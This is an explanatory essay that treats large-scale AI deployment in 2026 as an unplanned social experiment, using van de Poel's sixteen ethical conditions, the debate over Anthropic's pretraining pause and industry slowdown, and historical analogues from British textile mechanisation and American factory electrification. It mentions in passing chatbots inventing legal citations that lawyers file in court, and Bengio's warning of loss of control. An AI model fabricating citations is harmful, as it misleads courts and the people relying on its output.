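# Large-scale AI deployment as an unplanned social experiment: what historical analogues teach and what they do not

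## What it means to call AI deployment an unplanned social experiment

Deployment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system available for real use. Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, deployment has far outpaced research on how AI affects work, schooling, politics and private life, and some scholars and AI researchers call it an experiment on society. An "unplanned social experiment" is the introduction of something new into a society when people can learn its effects only by introducing it and nobody has planned how to learn from it. Factory machinery, electric power and social media all arrived in roughly this way, and each left some record of what people predicted, what happened and how anyone found out.

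OpenAI and Google each report a number of AI users equal to more than a tenth of humanity. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all; ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two counts overlap and cover different periods, so they should not be added together. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI also opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, and a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects.

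### Engineering as experiment

The idea behind the label is older than AI. The sociologist Albion Small observed in 1921 that students of society, unlike laboratory scientists, mostly have to wait for events to provide their experiments. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger applied the idea to engineering in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. They argued that an engineer who releases a new product is experimenting on the people who will live with it, since nobody can know all its effects beforehand. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote in 1994 of "society as a laboratory" and were mainly concerned with risks that no amount of prior research would have predicted.

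Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, developed the idea into an ethical framework in 2016. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks on that basis. By this definition, Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer and camera, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in some respects and not others. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years but have almost no experience of storing waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, teachers have learned something about how chatbots affect homework in four years of their use, but they cannot yet know how growing up with chatbots affects people as adults.

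Such ignorance matters more if the mistakes it causes are hard to correct later, and David Collingridge argued in 1980 that they usually are. His argument is known as the control dilemma. While a technology is young, its makers and regulators can change it easily, but they do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, firms, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

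Most attempts to escape it have tried to improve foresight, so that designers can deal with bad effects before they occur. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because surprises remain and people looking for future harms tend to focus on thrilling but very unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's 1986 picture of tiny self-copying robots that consume all the matter on the planet. It drew attention away from duller but more pressing questions about nanotechnology, and Drexler later conceded that it was improbable.

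Van de Poel's answer to the dilemma is to introduce a technology gradually, monitor its social effects, and use the findings to change both the technology and the way it enters society. He takes this from Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal reform to revolution because small steps let people learn from error, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that governments with limited information can do little better than "muddle through". On this view, society will be running an experiment in any case and can choose only whether to run it deliberately.

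Gradual introduction escapes the dilemma only if a technology's effects become measurable before the technology becomes hard to change. Otherwise, even careful monitoring delivers its results too late, unless somebody slows the introduction to keep the technology changeable for longer. Judges discover legal citations invented by chatbots within weeks, when they look up the cases. An effect on how children learn to write might take ten years to measure, while Gemini added some 350 million monthly users in one year.

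### Consent and the sixteen conditions

In medicine, each subject of an experiment must give informed consent. Martin and Schinzinger proposed the same test for engineering. When nobody can identify the affected individuals, they would accept a substitute in which the information a rational person would need is widely published and a group representing people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk gives consent.

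Van de Poel rejects informed consent as the test. A drug trial puts mostly its own participants at risk, whereas a reactor meltdown or a chemical explosion harms whoever lives nearby, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however much everyone else would benefit. The information needed for consent may also not exist. Doctors usually know at least what a drug could do, even when the probabilities are vague, but some of the possible effects of an experimental technology are themselves unknown. Martin and Schinzinger did not settle whether consent by a representative group has to be unanimous. If it does, each member of the group has a veto, and if a majority is enough, the arrangement looks more like a vote than like consent.

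Van de Poel starts instead from the four principles of medical ethics from which consent rules derive: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on human subjects, the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American "Common Rule", under these principles. He then rewrote the resulting duties as sixteen conditions for technologies whose risks are collective and partly unknown. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which van de Poel co-wrote, lists them all. The table shortens their wording and puts each condition under its main principle, though a few serve two.

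| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. No other reasonable way remains to learn about the risks and benefits |
| | 2. Someone monitors data and risks, with regard for privacy |
| | 3. Those responsible are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment |
| | 4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable |
| | 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large harms and to learn more |
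| | 6. The set-up stays flexible and avoids lock-in |
| | 7. The experiment does not undermine resilience |
| Beneficence | 8. There is reason to expect social benefits |
| | 9. Everyone knows who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, adapts and stops it |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The subjects receive information about it |
| | 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it |
| | 12. The subjects have a say in how it runs |
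| | 13. The subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or stand to gain in particular |
| | 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly |
| | 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation |

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, and he expects people to revise the list as they use it. The list is also not a description of how governments behave. Robaey and Simons (2015), in *Responsible Management of Social Experiments*, compared existing policies on uncertain technologies with six values of their own and found that justice was the most lacking.

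### AI deployment against four of the conditions

Monitoring (condition 2) is the condition AI companies seem to meet best, but their usage logs alone don't show how a product affects people. Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, notes in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that software firms have long treated a product as a "continual beta", never quite finished, and watch people use it in real time. To measure the product's effect on people, a researcher also needs a comparison group of similar people or places not exposed to it. If pupils who use a chatbot get worse marks, a researcher can't tell from the log alone whether the chatbot lowered their marks or struggling pupils turn to chatbots. Even in education, where one might expect many such studies, Dekker and colleagues found rigorous evidence on AI teaching tools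 scarce, along with recent signs that AI can undermine learning as easily as improve it.

Even basic reporting of AI incidents is patchy. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, said that the world needs a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting one. This suggests that existing arrangements are inadequate.

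The ability to stop (condition 3) became a subject of public debate in late 2026. A clinical trial has a stopping rule, a result specified in advance that will end the trial. The nearest thing in AI is a set of steps announced on November 30 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that puts the delay at November to January and gives its main purposes as improving alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic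 will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

This is only partly a stopping rule. The 14 days restrict what Anthropic does with a new model in its own laboratories and do not affect public use. The six weeks delay a model that does not exist yet, while deployed models stay in use. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary, so the decision rests with the company. Anthropic has also paused some model launches, which is closer to what van de Poel had in mind, because the public becomes involved at launch.

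Critics attacked the size of the steps. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who brakes from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was milder in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. No American lead over China is that long, so on this view the slowdown has to be international. The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. If it takes a year or two, delays of a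 few weeks at one company are a meaningful fraction of that time.

Whether the whole industry could be stopped or slowed is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Bengio argued at the UN that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies which say they would slow down if they could are able to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. The request presupposes that no adequate mechanism existed.

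Companies sometimes stop on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson, writing in Transformer, a publication on AI, thought the decision looked right but that OpenAI was the wrong body to make it. That objection belongs under conditions 9 and 11. Stopping may not undo the effects, because an experiment can permanently change what it tests, as when a load test bends a beam. Switching off a chatbot would not bring back the jobs, study habits or customer service departments that disappeared while it was running.

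Developers have their best case on scaling up (condition 5). OpenAI gave Dots to subscribers on higher-priced plans in September 2026 and to the $20 plan in December, and companies commonly defend early release, under a policy known as iterative deployment, as a way of learning from real use. But Van de Poel's condition requires more than a sequence of releases. People can learn from a stage if they have decided beforehand what to look for and what finding would hold back the next one. For AI in schools, Dekker and colleagues propose that researchers first explore the likely impact with the people concerned, then test small prototypes in controlled settings, and only then run field experiments on representative samples. They would recommend this sequence for tools that leave the teacher in charge and require it for tools that take over part of the supervision. The three months between OpenAI's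 releases could allow for this kind of learning, or could simply be a way to manage demand.

The European Union has tried to allow staged testing through "regulatory sandboxes", limited settings in which people use an AI product while regulators study it. Taylor doubts that these can contain generative AI, which produces text and images, because firms are already building it into the lower layers of ordinary software and it is hard to tell where the sandbox ends.

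Her point applies even more strongly to withdrawal (condition 13). Anyone can close a ChatGPT account, but far fewer can avoid a technology that developers and institutions are now integrating into schools, search bars and smartphones (CBS News, 2026, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). People who never touch a chatbot still receive email that one wrote, compete for jobs against applicants who use one, and may appear before a court where a lawyer has filed a brief with invented cases. Withdrawing therefore protects them from the risks of using AI but hardly at all from the risks of living among people who use it. The difficulty of withdrawing also makes monitoring harder, because the people who stay out are the natural comparison group, and comparisons with them become less meaningful as they become fewer and more unusual.

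### The dispute over the word "experiment"

Taylor uses the word "experiment" as an accusation. Medicine acquired the Nuremberg Code in 1947 and the Belmont Report in 1979 after researchers had abused their subjects, and she sees no institution protecting people from AI experiments in the same way. In her account, testing on captive populations was already normal before generative AI. Aid programmes tried out biometric payment systems in refugee camps, and families got rent-free housing in return for living inside a permanent marketing study. Regulation leaves individuals responsible for their own safety, although they are the subjects of a trial that somebody else is running.

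In Berlin on November 6, 2026, Yoshua Bengio said, "We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment", and that about a dozen people are running it, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). He wants frontier AI to be licensed as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy are, and wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

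That remedy does not quite fit the problem. A licence depends on tests before release, but deployment is called a social experiment because some effects appear only afterwards. Pre-release tests are useful for a system that can break into computers, and van de Poel's first condition requires them. For slow effects on schooling or friendship, an examiner could check little in advance. Drug regulators face the same limit and keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. A licensing scheme for AI would need to do the same, or it would miss the effects that appear only after release.

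Defenders of the companies can reply that careful developers don't release models blindly or leave the results unexamined, a position Amodei's essay states well. He rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside examiners who have much the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require them, along with risk assessments and audits. All of this counts against the charge of recklessness, but it is mostly study of the model, which can be very thorough without measuring the model's effects on society.

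Some philosophers object instead that calling AI deployment an experiment makes it sound more controlled than it is, because without a design it is only change. In science, an experimenter stands outside the system under study, decides what to vary, holds other things steady and can stop the experiment. Nobody stands outside a society that is adopting AI. Developers, users, regulators and critics all belong to that society and change it for their own reasons, and developers revise their products while people are using them, so it is unclear afterwards what anyone has learned, or about what.

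The objection is strongest against Bengio's version, which has a dozen people in charge. It is weaker against van de Poel's, which accepts that such experiments have no clearly identifiable experimenter and that the learning is by trial and error. The objection is also slightly overstated for AI, because a company that can send one version of a model to half its users and another to the rest has the kind of control that experimenters want, at least over its own product and over effects that stay with the individual user. But it cannot assign half of a labour market, or half of a generation of schoolchildren, to a world without AI. Much of the label's meaning therefore lies in the word "unplanned". The label is fair if it means that the effects are unknown and there is no experimental design, but misleading if it suggests that someone is collecting the results.

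### Learning without a design

Occasionally, events rather than researchers expose some people to a technology and not others. Researchers can use this natural experiment to estimate the technology's effect by comparing the two groups. For example, if a cable fault cut one district off from chatbots for a school term while the next district kept them, researchers could compare the schools in each. The estimate would be sound only if the fault affected the schools in no other way. It would also describe a term without chatbots in a country where they are widely used, which differs from a country that never had them.

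The other resource is the past. A historical analogue is a past case that people use to reason about a present one because the two share features thought to matter. It can suggest how an outcome might come about. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster calculates a base rate, the share in which some outcome occurred. The choice of either is open to dispute, since AI is at once a consumer product, an industrial technology and a medium, and each description brings in a different set of cases. How far an analogy holds should be tested feature by feature before anyone relies on it.

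It also matters how precise a forecast one wants from history. There are three levels of precision, which a child's first year at nursery can illustrate. A forecast of *kind* says what sort of thing can happen, for example that the child will catch infections from other children. A forecast of *direction* says whether a quantity will rise or fall and roughly when, for example that the parents will miss more days of work in the first winter than in the year before, and fewer by the third. A forecast of *detail* says exactly what will happen, where and how much, such as a fever of 39 degrees on the second Tuesday in November. Most parents can make the first two with some confidence, but nobody can make the third.

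The grades of forecast are useful for different decisions. A forecast of kind is enough reason for a parent to keep medicine in the house, and a forecast of direction is enough reason to save up leave for the winter. The parent would need a forecast of detail to know which meeting to cancel. The grades also differ in how easily they can be wrong. A forecast of kind is useful only if it rules something out, which "there may be problems" does not.

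Much of what people said about AI in the autumn of 2026 fits these categories. Bengio's three global threats (catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control) are forecasts of kind. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small is a conditional forecast of direction, with no date. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, wrote that AI researchers had predicted, years or even decades in advance, most of the harms now coming from leading models. If he is right, those researchers forecast the kinds of harm well, but it remains unclear whether any of them could have given the year or the amount.

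## The mechanisation of British textile work, 1770–1850

Between 1770 and 1850, machines took over cotton spinning in Britain, and then weaving. Nobody planned to measure the effect on hand spinners and weavers, but weavers petitioned Parliament so often that its committees collected figures on their pay. Statisticians later built these figures into series long enough to compare with what people at the time had predicted.

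### How one machine made the weavers' trade and another destroyed it

Spinning twists raw cotton into yarn, and weaving turns the yarn into cloth. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 hours on factory machines by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at looms in their own cottages, and demand for them rose sharply because there was so much cheap yarn to weave. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, according to figures quoted in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020).

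Robert Allen, another economic historian, thinks this prosperity led to the power loom, which then ended it. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, had spent about £30,000 on power looms from the 1780s onwards without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 was profitable, although it was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver. It could compete because women on lower wages worked it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and a new machine for preparing the yarn let each of them mind two looms.

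Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates how much weavers' high pay mattered to the adoption of power looms. At the cloth prices of 1800–17, a power loom broke even if its shuttle crossed the cloth 33 times a minute, averaged over the working day, and Horrocks's loom managed 35. If weavers' pay had stayed at its pre-boom level relative to labourers' pay, cloth would have been cheaper and the break-even speed would have been about 70, which engineers reached only around 1820. Ulster, where wages were low, provides a natural experiment. Linen weavers there still worked by hand in the 1840s, though a cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen. Manufacturers brought in power looms after the Famine reduced the workforce and wages rose.

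The table puts Allen's counts beside weekly pay from a series that the statistician George Wood published in 1910.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power | Weaver's weekly pay (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% | 75 (in 1770) |
| 1792 | 95,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 240 |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 2,400 | 1% | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99 |
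| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | – |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 | 97% | – |

A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a hand weaver's weekly income in 1797–1804 would have bought 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat. By 1818–25 a week's income bought 63% less food, averaged over four staples. By the middle of the century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

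Competition among weavers probably caused much of the early fall in their pay, and the power loom then prevented a recovery. About 85% of the fall between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and 56,000 more people were doing it in 1820 than in 1806. Acemoglu and Johnson connect the early fall with the power loom, as the usual story does. The number of power looms did rise sixfold between 1813 and 1820, but they still wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820.

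Many handloom weavers stayed in the trade regardless. Some historians attribute this to stubborn independence, since factory work meant fixed hours and an overseer. The weavers also had little other work available. Power-loom factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who cost less.

### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that most other workers gained little while the weavers suffered their losses. He estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. In the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described factory owners growing rich while wages stood still.

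For output, Allen took an estimate of national income in 1830 and extended it to earlier years using an index that Nick Crafts and Knick Harley had built for a few benchmark years. He interpolated the years between and divided by the number of people in work, which is an estimate for the years before the first census, in 1801. For wages, he divided Charles Feinstein's series for the average earnings of manual workers by a cost-of-living index. He then raised every figure by 14% to allow for salaried and self-employed people, which changes the level of the series but not its growth rate.

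Allen explains the pause by saving. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment came from the owners of capital and land, and he estimates it as

investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents.

New machinery raised the demand for capital, including houses and drains for the growing towns. Employers could not easily use extra labour instead, so profits took a larger share of income. Higher profits paid for more investment, and around the middle of the century the stock of capital caught up with demand and wages began to rise with output. When Allen reran his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth almost vanished, because there were no extra workers to house and equip.

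Crafts disputes several of these numbers. He finds that output per worker rose 39% by Allen's own method, not 46%. The 12% rise in wages comes from Feinstein's original index, and Allen's preferred prices give 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf find that real wages rose 35% over the same sixty years, and Gregory Clark finds 46.5%, which would mean that wages more than kept up with output per worker.

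Clark and Feinstein largely agree on nominal wages but disagree on the cost of living, especially on how to account for bread. Clark at first put bread and flour at 18.5% of a working family's budget, compared with Feinstein's roughly 30%, partly because he used a 1734 political pamphlet that gave a very low share. He later raised the share, but he still estimates bread prices from wheat prices, although records of actual bread prices survive. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen on both points. The choice of index matters mostly after 1815. All three series are flat before then, but from 1815 to 1851 real wages rise by 51% on Clark's index and by 25% on Allen's.

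Crafts accepts Allen's figures for living standards but denies that employers were taking a growing share of output at labour's expense. Labour's share of national income is

(*w*/*p*) ÷ (*Y*/*L*),

where *w* is the wage, *p* is the price of what the economy produces and *Y*/*L* is output per worker. Allen had no good series for *p* and used the price of what workers bought. But cotton cloth, much of it for export, was getting cheaper relative to food and rent, so the two prices moved apart. With the right *p*, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, where Allen had it falling to 44%. Profits did take a larger share, but the landowners lost it.

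This leaves a smaller pause in wage growth, but still a long one. In Crafts's table, the purchasing power of earnings rose by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose by about 20%. He considers even this a good result, because population growth as fast as Britain's in this period would have cut real wages sharply in earlier centuries. The new machinery was also slow to raise national productivity, so the gains to share were smaller than one might expect from the famous inventions. Weavers' pay still collapsed, whichever price index is used.

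### What people at the time expected

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, was at first optimistic about how machinery would affect workers. When John Barton wrote to him in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, Ricardo rejected the argument, and two years later he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Events in cotton spinning supported his view. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the growing cotton trade soon absorbed most of the people the machines displaced in the cotton districts. However, Allen points out that women in wool-spinning villages elsewhere lost their earnings and could not replace them.

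By 1821 Ricardo had changed his mind, and he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. In its main example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages. One year he has half his workers build a machine instead of producing food and other necessaries. At the end of the year he owns the machine but has only £5,500 left for wages, so more than half the work disappears while his profit stays the same. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress moved Ricardo, though they concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his view. He had entered Parliament in 1819, when the weavers' protests were at their height, and sat on its committee on poor relief.

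Ricardo's chapter was a good forecast of the kind of effect machinery could have, since it contradicted the common belief that machinery always benefits workers as a class. Ricardo did not predict which workers would lose, or for how long. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were more specific. In April 1812 crowds attacked power-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton in Lancashire, when power looms wove about 1% of British cotton cloth. The crowds expected the machine to take the weavers' living, and within a generation it had, so they correctly forecast the direction of change in their own trade. Machine-breaking was a less reliable guide to wages in general, as the riots of 1779 show.

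Nobody forecast how long the pause in wage growth would last. Ricardo and Thomas Malthus expected population growth to keep pushing wages back to subsistence, and Karl Marx expected labour-saving machinery to hold them down. Their predictions fit the early nineteenth century fairly well, but all three mistook a temporary pause for a permanent condition. Wages were already starting to rise when Engels published his book. The optimists had not expected a pause at all. Nobody could have settled the question at the time, because economists built the national wage and price series only much later, and they still disagree about how to treat bread in them.

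### AI and entry-level jobs

Economists can now follow AI's effects on employment month by month. The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records of between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from ADP, an American payroll company. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far AI could do or assist the work, and compares employment in each since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (an index of 89 against 110). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

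Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with a task.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. One rival explanation is that high interest rates hit the same occupations. The economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. They acknowledge other doubts that are harder to answer. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in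 national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new results, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The economists call their findings descriptive, not causal.

French data show a similar but weaker pattern. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms did. The slowdown in entry-level hiring in exposed work therefore seems real in both countries. We do not yet know how much of it AI caused, which is unsurprising given that historians still cannot determine how much of the weavers' losses before 1820 came from the power loom and how much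 from overcrowding in the trade.

The weavers also show that job counts can hide falling pay, since their number kept rising until 1820 while their pay more than halved. In the American data, by contrast, base pay has held up and hiring has fallen. One likely reason for the difference is that merchants could cut a weaver's piece rate from one week to the next, while firms rarely cut salaries.

### What carries over to AI

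Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers' gains from new machinery depend on whether it creates new tasks for people and on how much bargaining power workers have. Employers hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, and a machine can raise average output per worker while leaving an extra worker with almost nothing to add. New tasks make extra workers worth hiring again. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, so employers could keep most of the gains from the machines. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI will reduce both the need for extra workers and workers' bargaining power if firms use it mainly for automation and surveillance.

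The British evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Railways and heavy industry brought new kinds of work in roughly the decades when unions and the vote spread, so the two causes are hard to separate, and Allen's model reproduces the upturn in wages without either. New jobs had also begun to appear earlier. Crafts notes that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, but this growth did not save the weavers' livelihoods. For AI, then, it matters both whether new tasks appear and whether they go to the people who lost the old ones.

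The weavers' boom also shows that workers' present gains from a technology do not prove that their jobs are safe. In 1800 a weaver could fairly have said that machines had made his skill more valuable. Experienced workers whose occupations are growing alongside AI are in a similar position today, and if Allen is right, their high pay is itself an incentive to automate the rest of their work. The comparison gives no reason to expect the same outcome in any particular occupation.

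Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, draws the usual lesson from the comparison, that long-run growth is likely and short-run shocks are inevitable. The British case supports this only if the short run can last as long as a working life. It can't be used to predict how long the shocks from AI will last, because the two cases differ too much. It took more than forty years after Horrocks's patent for power looms to produce 95% of cotton cloth, whereas surveys already find nearly half of American workers using generative AI within a few years of its release. Using a chatbot is a much smaller change than losing a trade, but workers may have less time to adjust. AI also applies to a wider range of work. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of British workers even in 1851, while AI can do some of the work in most office jobs.

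Modern workers can vote, and most rich countries have unemployment insurance, which should soften the losses. But American unemployment insurance fits the present pattern badly because it generally requires a record of earnings, which graduates who have never been hired don't have.

The most important difference is that AI might also take the new work that a recovery depends on. In the model of automation that Allen applies to the weavers, falling wages eventually correct the problem, because cheap labour gives firms a reason to invent new tasks for people. This works if people do those tasks better than machines, at least for a while. A power loom could only weave, so it was no threat to a railway clerk, but an AI system might learn a new task as quickly as a person can. Ricardo considered the extreme case in a letter of June 1821, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour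 did, there would be no demand for labour.

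## The electrification of American factories, 1890–1930

American manufacturers began driving machinery with electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not take off until the 1920s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the Stanford economic historian Paul David, made this delay famous. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, had remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered, as History News Network summarises it, that an observer in 1900 would have found just as little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Light bulbs and power stations were about twenty years old by then, but manufacturers had not yet rebuilt their factories around electricity. The same argument now supports forecasts that AI will change the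 economy slowly.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' journals of the period to reconstruct how electricity replaced this system.

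At first, factory owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. They could then shut down one workshop while another worked overtime, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. The last step, called unit drive, was to put a motor on each machine and remove the shafts. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War.

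The coal savings mattered little because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Even at 3%, burning a quarter less coal would cut total costs by less than 1%. The large gains came from removing the shafts. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes overhead and put up single-storey buildings with lighter roofs. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its floor. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to report their experience, so they probably overstate the benefits.

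The table shows the electric share of factory power alongside two measures of manufacturing productivity. The figures come from *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), a longer report by Devine. The economist John Kendrick produced the productivity indexes in it.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
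|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 factories got more than half their power from electric motors, but output per unit of capital was at its lowest. Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years before 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the same break in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital), which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

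### Why the gains took so long

Owners rarely profited from replacing a factory that still worked, because they would have had to write off the engine, the shafts and often the building. Unit drive therefore spread mainly through new plants, many of which were built in the 1920s, and some old factories kept their shafts until the 1960s. The spread of unit drive also depended on electricity becoming cheap and widely available. In 1909 on-site generators powered 64% of the motor capacity in factories, but by 1919 utilities powered 57% of it, and their rates had fallen substantially in real terms.

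The design of the machines was another obstacle. In 1904 one engineer called for toolmakers to redesign them completely around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described this as only a trend. Many manufacturers also lacked the skill to use motors well. In 1905 the utility Detroit Edison announced that it would lend them motors and do the engineering and installation free of charge.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's assembly line was also spreading through industry. David and Wright think that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. Productivity growth accelerated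 in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, but both electricity and expensive labour could be that cause. Output per unit of capital did rise more in the industries that electrified more, so electricity very likely contributed to the surge, though how much is uncertain.

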